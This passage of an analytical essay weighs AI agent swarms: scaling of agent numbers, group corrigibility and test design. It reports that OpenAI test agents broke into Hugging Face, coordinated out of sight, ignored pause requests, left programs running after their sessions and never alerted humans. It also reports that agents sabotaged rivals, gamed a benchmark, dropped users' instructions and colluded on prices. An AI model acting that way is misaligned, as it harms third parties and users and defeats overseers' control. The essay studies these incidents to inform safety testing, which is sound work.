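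The extra agents probably account for much of the speed, but they are unlikely to explain the smaller number of tokens, since larger teams tend to repeat more work. The 1,000 agents had a newer model. They also had a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved. Having part of the job already done makes it easier to write a shorter proof and to divide up the work.

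In October 2026, OpenAI used thousands of agents to study a Parkinson-like disease. They analysed millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and found possible clues about how such diseases develop, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. If 2,000 agents were busy the whole time, one agent would need about six weeks to do the same work. That saving is useful, but testing the clues in the laboratory would take much longer than 32 minutes, and more agents couldn't speed up the biological processes involved.

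### Do more agents add intelligence, or only speed?

The writer Ramez Naam made the best-known case against expecting too much from large swarms in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026). Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he collected, the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly as the number of agents rose, and may have stopped.

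Naam argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and the cycle speeds up. Some forecasts of this assume that a company could run millions of AI researchers at once. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

He illustrates this with two charts that compare the experiments with the forecasts' assumptions. One goes up to 100 agents and the other up to a billion. Every curve is scaled so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. The experimental curves are far below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and the gap becomes enormous at a billion.

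The second chart depends heavily on extrapolation. Suppose one curve rises with the square root of the number of agents, and another rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in agents. At 100 agents, the first has gained 4.2 units and the second 2. At a billion agents, they have gained about 14,600 units and 9. A difference that might be hard to measure in a small experiment becomes a factor of more than a thousand. This is a problem for Naam's extrapolation and equally for forecasts that assume large gains.

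Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. He lists measurements to track and makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment. He would change his conclusion if agents became much better at dividing up hard problems, although he suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may limit such improvement.

A week after Naam's essay, Giansiracusa (2026) took nearly the opposite position in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, arguing that what matters most is what a colony of models can accomplish together, rather than what each can do alone. Some of the best evidence for that position had appeared in September in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents that shared a directory of files with the same number of agents working independently.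 The agents had no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team did about as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size.

The teams also found better solutions to open-ended problems. In one task, agents had to pack shapes made of squares as tightly as possible. In another, they had to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy.

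| Task | Best of four independent agents | Four agents that communicated | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Recognising digits (fewer bytes are better) | 3,160 | 1,957 | 2,461 |

These gains are in quality, so they count against the claim that extra agents add only speed. Park and colleagues also found a task that a team could solve reliably but no single agent could solve. However, the teams needed plenty of computation and a clear measure of progress. Without these, independent agents sometimes did better. The teams in these tests had a few dozen members at most, while Naam's main claim is about adding thousands or millions more.

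A very large swarm solved Navier–Stokes, a hard problem, but that doesn't refute Naam's argument. Refuting it would require showing that the same model couldn't solve the problem with far fewer agents. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument mattered while the underlying models were improving so quickly with or without swarms.

### How many researchers are 10,000 agents worth?

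In the forecasts that Naam criticises, progress depends on the number of researchers. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, uses such models to think about whether AI progress will accelerate. In a common version, N researchers make progress N^λ times as fast as one researcher, where λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, multiplies it by 1.41 if λ is 0.5, and has no effect if λ is 0.

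| λ | 100 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as | 1,000,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With λ = 0.5, the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes would have progressed 100 times as fast as one agent, doing in 88 hours what one agent could do in about a year. With λ = 0.1, one agent would have needed only nine days to do the same work. The figure of 100 years is correct only if λ is 1, which would mean that no agent ever repeated another's work or waited for its results.

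The cost of the speedup also depends on λ. If one agent could have found the proof in a year at 40 tokens a second, it would have written about 1.3 billion tokens, a hundredth of what the swarm wrote. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, those tokens would cost about $63,000, compared with $6.5 million for the swarm's. A company in a race may be willing to pay a hundred times as much to finish in four days instead of a year.

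Forecasters can't easily measure λ, so they usually look at history. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c × N^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A has grown at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must have just made up for the increasing difficulty. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of N.

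For example, if the number of researchers grew by 20 percent a year and the quality of algorithms by 30 percent, λ/β would be 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that once AI does all the research, the feedback loop could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computer chips. But the ratio would be 1.5 whether λ were 0.75 and β 0.5, or λ were 0.3 and β 0.2. Both pairs fit the history equally well, yet 10,000 agents would count as 1,000 researchers with the first pair and as 16 with the second. A company therefore can't work out from the historical growth rates what it would gain from suddenly adding thousands of agents.

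In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose by a factor of 124, while the number of experiments per researcher rose by a factor of only 1.6. If we used tokens as a measure of agents and experiments as a measure of progress, λ would be about 0.1. Both are poor measures. Experiments also need chips, so a chip shortage could have limited their number, and some of the extra tokens may have made the experiments better.

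Naam and the forecasters are also partly measuring different things. N^λ represents the speed of research, which Naam agrees more agents would increase. That could be enough to accelerate AI research if it consists mainly of many problems that today's models can already solve. But if it depends on a few breakthroughs that no copy can make, even a high λ measured on easier problems would be misleading.

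### A ceiling on useful researchers

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticises these forecasts for assuming that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Yet with λ = 0.5, the standard model implies that enough engineers could do it.

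Trammell proposes that only a limited number of researchers can do useful work on a problem at any moment. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and λ is 0.5. Then 10,000 agents would count as 32 researchers rather than 100, and a million agents would also count as 32. Better tools could raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many improvements at once.

The chance of an intelligence explosion then depends partly on how quickly these tools improve. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or progress may speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion in technology, so he is less sceptical than Naam.

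Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new instances can start with the same weights and context and don't need years of education. But identical copies have a disadvantage. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because they would all have had the same biases. He hopes that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

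To find the limit, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The researchers would record the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### How the shape of a task limits a swarm

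A simulation can show where such a limit might come from. The one in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The first layer has only one step, and most of the others are in the upper half of the network. A step in the last layer takes ten times as long as the first step.

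Chai based the network's shape on two real searches by AI systems for better training methods, one for language models and one for image generators. When an agent has no more steps ready to work on, a coordinator starts a new agent on a different step that is ready.

These settings give a rough estimate of the returns to adding agents, ignoring random variation and coordination overhead. All the steps together take about 3,000 units of time, and the critical path takes about 94. Brent's bound gives the minimum speed-up for a swarm that never leaves an agent idle when a step is ready. The last column shows the value of λ that would produce the same gain as each tenfold increase in agents.

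| Agents | Speed-up over one agent | λ for the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.1 |

No number of agents could finish more than about 32 times as fast as one. In this task, λ changes with the number of agents. The work divides almost perfectly among ten agents, but going from 100 to 1,000 helps very little, so results from one swarm size may not hold at another.

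The result depends heavily on the shape of the network. Hundreds of agents could work at the same time if 722 of the 723 steps depended only on the first one, but a second agent would have nothing to do if all the steps formed a single chain.

A researcher looking for the best training method cares only about the best result, so Chai also scores each run by the highest value among its finished steps. Near the start of the network, about five in six changes improve on the method they modify, but in the last layer only one in three does. The best method is usually near the end, about 94 percent of the way down in a typical simulated task. A swarm that tries every early variation at once may therefore raise its score quickly, but it still has to work through a long series of steps to find the best method.

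Independent attempts have a different advantage in the simulation, because each one explores its own network, and some networks lead to better methods than others. Only about one in six networks contains a method that scores at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. If ten agents each explored a separate network to the end, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one network contained such a method. If they cooperated on a single network, they would finish it nearly eight times as fast, but the chance would be only about 17 percent. OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes combined the two approaches. Its groups explored different directions at first, and the researchers later concentrated agents on the most promising problem and shared the best ideas between groups.

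## Can a group be dangerous when no member is?

A group of agents can be dangerous because of what it can do or what it tends to do. Two agents with different permissions may be able to publish a company's payroll together when neither could alone, but that doesn't mean they would. Tendencies are harder to test, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently once it sees what other agents are doing.

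Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Will Anderson quotes this warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and argues that this has now happened. Anderson and Hammond both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

One of Anderson's examples is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards by having one instance of Claude divide the operation into small tasks that looked harmless, then having other instances carry them out. The instances doing the tasks didn't need a harmful aim, because the hackers supplied it. A single instance could have done the same tasks one after another if the hackers had cleared its context between tasks, so the safeguards failed because of the separate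 contexts rather than the number of agents.

### Agents that would each accept a shutdown

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or -6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person will block the action if it is harmful. A robot that is unsure what the person wants therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

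*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. In its main example, two nations' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| This system | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
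| Waits for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best, so each system is corrigible by itself. Both also do best if both wait. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. If both act, neither can do better by changing its choice alone, so they can get stuck acting.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if such an outcome is possible, however unlikely. With these payoffs, a system choosing between acting and waiting should act without approval only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to act.

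Those systems are rivals, but the problem can also arise between agents with the same interests. In the two-agent model that Agrawal and colleagues analyse in detail, an agent working alone waits for approval if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where μ is the average value it expects from its action, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how unreliable the person's decisions are. If the values of the two agents' actions simply add up, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. The other agent's action then raises or lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so the best option stays the same.

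Agents that would each wait for a person's decision when alone may not wait when their actions affect each other. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, so the limit is 2 and each agent would wait if it were alone. Now suppose the two actions together earn a bonus of 2. If one agent acts, the other's action is worth 3 on average. This is above the limit, so the second agent is confident enough to act rather than risk a mistaken refusal. If the person never made mistakes, waiting would never be the worse choice.

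This is a proof about idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, not an experiment on language models. It shows that a developer can't tell how corrigible a group is from how corrigible its members are without also knowing how the members' actions combine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended most of them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

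These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the answers by other means, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about the grader. But the grader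 checked only the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents cited the others as a reason to go on. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

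A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

Peer pressure was probably not the main cause. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By these labels, 97 were looking for information about the grader, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent can be influenced by its peers without saying so, but most of these agents had a motive of their own.

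### Could one agent have done the same?

The agents were not harmless before they met. As Will Anderson points out, they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. One agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from its servers. A single instance with the same notes, time and computing budget might have done much of the rest.

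A single agent can also carry bad behaviour forward through its notes. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) mentions a later case, documented by OpenAI, in which one agent passed behaviour from one of its contexts to the next.

The board did give the agents some information that a lone agent couldn't have obtained. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the grader. Some agents nearing the end of their budgets left behind programs that would report to the board after the agents stopped, even though this put their own results at risk. A series of single instances could have done this too, but someone would still have had to be there to read the report.

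Wijk and colleagues conclude that some of the experiments would have been impossible for a lone agent. They are far less sure how much coordination helped overall, because it may also have distracted the agents. During the study period, the agents never found a general way to fool the grader they imagined.

The incident also offers some evidence of a group goal. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective". One agent reasoned that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, which nobody at OpenAI had assigned. But the agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, so they did not behave as if they were following a single plan.

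Will Anderson expects rogue swarms to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and the goals that spread will tend to be ambitious. Anderson concedes that the evidence from this incident is mixed, because the agents stayed focused on passing their test.

### What the test conditions leave open

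OpenAI ran the agents without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It did not monitor their reasoning during the test, and it thinks its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

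OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training its agents to work in teams. Anthropic's models have shown the problem too. Will Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report running the same agents without a message board, so nobody can say how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The investigators also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

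The investigators' account has other weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the agents' records, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. *The Crowd in the Machine* treats the account as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction.

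### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic deliberately created a conflict after seeing a similar one in real use. It asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. Each instance started with no information about the other two. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software to keep the others from removing it. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a victory by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, though in some of them, one agent had first locked the others out.

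Conflicting instructions caused the fight. Three ordinary scripts that each installed a different version of a program would also keep overwriting each other's work, without any hostility. A single instance that received all three instructions would see the contradiction and could ask which one to follow.

But every model received the same instructions, so whether the instances chose sabotage or negotiation depended on the model. A tester who gave a single instance one of these instructions would see it rewrite a program but learn nothing about how it treats a rival.

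A truce isn't always what the users wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users, whose decision it was.

### Matching prices and jammed queues

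Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny using a public price board.

Sellers can keep prices high without sending each other messages. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10, sell it for 15 and split 100 customers equally, so each makes 125 a round. One of them could cut its price to 14, win every customer and make 400 in that round. But if the others then cut their prices to 10, all four will make nothing, and after three such rounds the first seller will have made less than if it had kept its price at 15. A seller that expects this response keeps its price high.

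Human sellers can reason the same way, and a short script can copy the lowest price on a board. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition also makes prices equal, at close to 10. The evidence is stronger in the version with private messages, where the agents explicitly agreed not to compete. Nobody told them to collude, and a test with only one seller could not have shown that they would.

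In the job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. A simpler explanation is that the agents kept retrying without slowing down, and because they ran on similar models, they all made the same bad choice. Ordinary scripts also overload queues if they all keep retrying, and programmers usually prevent this by making each script wait longer after every refusal.

The danger in this case comes from volume. If a system can handle 1,000 requests a second, one agent that sends 30 does no harm, but 40 such agents send 1,200 and overload it. A tester who thought to check could predict this from one instance by multiplying its request rate by the number of agents.

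### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents can also come to agree when they have no reason to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns seeing all the others' choices and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers neither rewarded agreement nor asked for it.

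Most of the models tended to pick the more popular option. Suppose 60 of 100 agents have chosen A. If an agent that sees this picks A 60 percent of the time, the split stays the same on average. If it picks A 75 percent of the time, the majority grows, which makes the next agents even more likely to pick A. The researchers found that one number, the strength of this tendency, accounted for the differences between the models. The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet line up.

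Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest in the experiment. These are older models, but the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

A one-line program that copies the majority would produce the same agreement, so the result doesn't show that the agents understood each other or meant to cooperate. De Marzo argues that conformity could still lead a population of well-behaved agents into a harmful state and keep it there. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither option was right or harmful. Agents that follow the majority when nothing is at stake might resist it when it is wrong.

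In principle, a tester could have predicted this group's behaviour from a single instance by showing it many splits and recording its choices. But a tester who never showed it a crowd would have missed the tendency.

### Why copies fail together

Instances of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. On the OpenAI network, an agent founded the main message board without knowing that others had set up a similar one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board a few days before, but new agents soon built another because deleting the messages had not changed the weights.

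Shared mistakes matter most when people rely on some agents to keep working while others fail. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day less than once in ten million days. If the same rare event causes all their failures, all 100 will fail together about once every 100 days. Both cases average one failure a day, so someone who looked only at the average would not notice the difference.

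Copies can also fail together when they are supposed to be opponents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all lose if everyone does it. When Anthropic's agents played this game, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced all their rewards.

Will Anderson describes two ways a model that usually behaves well could go wrong in many places at once. Agents may pass a harmful idea to each other, as they did on the message board. Or something they all read, such as a file in a company's shared code, may change how they behave. Blocking their messages would not help in the second case, because the agents need not communicate.

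The same problem affects monitoring, since copies with the same blind spots are likely to miss the same dangerous change. Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family, although models from different families also make some of the same errors.

### What a test of one instance can miss

Shared weights help with safety testing, because whatever a tester learns about one instance applies to every copy in the same situation. But the situation may include other agents, which a test of one instance normally leaves out. Anderson found few tests of groups in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only one was a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses.

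A tester can miss a rare tendency as easily as a rare ability, and in a group one agent may be enough to cause trouble. If one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board, and a company starts 30,000 agents, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will do it. The other agents then only have to find the board, without having the same rare idea themselves. So even a hundredfold reduction in a dangerous tendency may not be enough for a large fleet.

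A tester can look for some of these problems by surrounding one instance with scripted peers. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

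A similar test could place an instance on a message board where hundreds of scripted peers are already breaking the rules, to see whether it joins them. This would be much cheaper than running a swarm. But scripted peers can send only messages that the tester has thought of, whereas the agents on OpenAI's network invented deadlines, vetoes and digital signatures within five days.

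## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

For two of the four meanings of "new power", the more-of-the-same view and the difference-in-kind view predict the same results, so no experiment can decide between them in those cases.

| Meaning of "new power" | More-of-the-same view | Difference-in-kind view | Can an experiment decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing what one instance never could | Impossible if the one instance has unlimited time and storage | Most versions can accept this | No |
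| Meeting a deadline | A group finishes sooner if the work divides | The same | No |
| Succeeding more reliably | A group does no better than one instance or separate attempts with the same tokens, tools and information | A group that communicates does better | Yes |
| Having a property no member has | Tests of one instance predict what the group will do | Some behaviour appears only when agents interact | Yes, for some properties |

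The imitation argument settles the first row without an experiment. Both views predict the results in the second row, such as a thousand agents finishing six weeks of work in an hour, so these results aren't good evidence for swarms, even though they may sound like it.

The last row needs some care, because nobody disputes that a swarm can survive the loss of one agent simply by having others. The two sides disagree about cases where a tester has examined one instance thoroughly and the group still does something unexpected. De Marzo's agents, which drifted towards whichever option was more popular, are a borderline case. A tester could have predicted the drift from one instance, but only by showing it a crowd's choices. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on whether a test of one instance may include that.

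### A ladder of comparisons

Suppose an experimenter has a swarm of ten agents repair software bugs, using 2 million tokens per bug, and scores each repair with hidden tests. Comparing the swarm with one ordinary run would not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of a larger token budget, so the experimenter also tests systems in between the two.

| System | Tokens | What the step introduces |
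|---|---|---|
| 1. One instance, ordinary run | 200,000 | Starting point |
| 2. One instance, longer run with a file of notes | 2 million | More work in sequence |
| 3. Ten independent instances, then a vote or verifier | 200,000 each | Separate attempts instead of one long one |
| 4. Ten independent instances, then one more that reads all their answers | 180,000 each, 200,000 for the reader | A model's judgement in choosing or combining answers |
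| 5. Ten instances that exchange messages as they work | 200,000 each, including messages read | Communication during the work |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the fourth system as the smallest one that communicates, and recommends it as the comparison for a team that gives free-form answers. A program can count votes for "B" on a multiple-choice test, but ten repairs to the same bug will rarely be identical, so it can't count them the same way.

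Suppose the five systems fix 40, 52, 58, 61 and 61 percent of the bugs, with the swarm last. Someone who tested only the first and last would credit the swarm with a 21-point gain, even though messages during the work added nothing. If the swarm had fixed 70 percent, its nine-point lead over the fourth system would be evidence for the difference-in-kind view. One long run may beat ten short ones, so the scores may not rise at every step, and the swarm has to beat the best of the other four.

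Systems 2 to 5 should use the same total number of tokens, but they can't also take the same time. At 40 tokens a second, one instance needs about 14 hours to write 2 million tokens, while ten instances working in parallel need less than an hour and a half. The experimenter therefore has to run the comparison twice. The first run tests ability by matching tokens and giving the single instance as long as it needs. The second matches elapsed time, so it tests which system can meet a deadline, and both views already expect the group to do better at that on divisible work.

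Tools are easier to match. If the swarm has ten machines and is allowed to run a practice test suite 50 times, the single instance should also get ten machines and 50 runs. Training matters too, because a model trained to work in teams may be unusually bad at working alone.

If each agent holds different evidence, testing the role of information takes two comparisons. Comparing the group with one instance that has all the evidence shows whether dividing it helped. Comparing the group with agents that vote without talking, each with only its own share, shows whether messages help the agents pool their evidence.

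### Running the agents one at a time

Even with this ladder, the swarm differs from a single instance in several ways at once. Its agents run simultaneously, keep separate contexts and read each other's messages. To remove only the simultaneity, an experimenter can run the ten agents one at a time through the same message board. The scaffold holds back new posts until the end of each round, as in the imitation argument.

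The imitation argument implies that, for a fixed set of bugs, the score should be the same apart from luck whether the agents run together or one at a time. A different score would suggest a cause outside the agents. Running them one at a time might lower the score because a website changed during the longer run, or raise it because the agents no longer compete for one machine's memory, as about 100 agents did in Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

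If the scores match, running the copies in parallel added only speed, as the more-of-the-same view holds. But the swarm whose copies run one at a time could still beat every system lower on the ladder. That advantage would come from the copies' separate contexts and the messages between them, and supporters of the difference-in-kind view could reasonably count it as evidence for their view.

A second run, in which one instance plays all ten parts in a single context with the same number of tokens, would narrow this down. If that instance does as well as the ten separate contexts, the team was only a way of organising the work. The nearest published evidence may be a finding by Xu and colleagues, cited by Paliskara and colleagues, that a single agent often matches a team of copies of one model.

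### Cutting the channel

In the opposite control, the agents still run at the same time but cannot send each other messages. Paliskara and colleagues used this control in their experiments with agents that served different users. On the shared computing budget, Opus 5's teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible outcome with messages and 7 percent without them. Sonnet 5's teams achieved 12 percent with messages and 2 percent without. So the messages helped a great deal, although a single agent serving everyone did better than either kind of team.

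Cutting off all communication between agents is hard. In the clinic, agents that couldn't message each other could still coordinate through the shared patient notes and the calendar.

Removing the message channel can also make agents fail for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. In the same clinic, agents running on GPT-5.6-terra often stopped responding when they had no channel. The software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of 120 episodes, and some patients who called back got no answer. The teams without messages succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often than the teams with them, but the retired agents may explain part of the gap.

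In a fair version, researchers would tell the agents that they have no channel, so that they don't wait for replies, and let them spend the saved tokens on more work. The same control could show how much a message board contributes to dangerous behaviour such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Replacing messages with irrelevant ones

Copies that debate may outperform copies that don't communicate for reasons other than the arguments they exchange. Receiving a message also gives a copy a second chance to answer, makes its context longer and may make it less confident in its first answer. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because patients can improve after taking any pill, so they give some patients a placebo.

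The placebo for agents is an irrelevant message. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. They acknowledge that this text could still help by showing useful arithmetic or a good format. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a placebo with less content, a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it is as long as the argument it replaces. But a model may react strangely to so much repetition.

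Bertalanič and Fortuna also had agents revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. They tested teams of ten on difficult mathematics and science questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Debate was no more accurate than this solitary revision and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) divides the effect further. Starting from the same first answer, the experimenters ask a model again with no peers, then with its peers' positions, and then with their reasoning as well. They count corrections and new mistakes separately. Average accuracy alone can hide the effect of the messages, because it stays the same if ten agents correct themselves and ten others abandon a right answer.

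*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that most of a message's influence came from its reasoning, but that models weighed identical text differently depending on who had supposedly written it. Debate barely improved on voting with the same amount of computation, and it made the agents' errors more alike.

One placebo result comes from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile experiment, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates in each of 200 puzzles. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right candidate.

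| System | Correct | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents vote without talking | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Five agents debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Five agents receive messages about other puzzles | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |
| One instance sees all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Irrelevant messages and guessing, in the third and fourth rows, both scored higher than debate. Without those rows, the results would seem to show that communication helped, because debate more than doubled the score of a silent vote.

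In the debates, all five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6 percent of puzzles. When an agent favoured the same wrong candidate as its four peers, it changed its choice 4 percent of the time in a real debate and 63 percent of the time with the placebo's irrelevant messages. So the placebo probably helped by getting confidently wrong agents to change their choice, which moved the group from a bad answer towards a random one.

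The placebo used 48 percent more tokens than the debate. The same four candidates' names also appeared in every puzzle, so a message about another puzzle could name the right candidate by accident. The 6.5-point gap could also be due to chance in a sample of 200. The result shows what a placebo can reveal, but it is weak evidence about stronger models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 groups did far better on a similar task.

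On ordinary multiple-choice questions, where every agent saw the same text, agents scored 56.7 percent when they debated with real arguments and 55.0 percent when they received placebo messages about other questions.

### How many tasks does a fair test need?

Many of the differences in these experiments are only a few percentage points, and small experiments can't measure them reliably. Suppose two systems are each right about 70 percent of the time, and a researcher wants to detect a difference of 3 points. If each system attempts its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per system is roughly

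n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the accuracy (0.7) and d is the difference (0.03). The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The answer is about 3,700 tasks for each system.

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. About 900 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 6 points, while detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 33,000.

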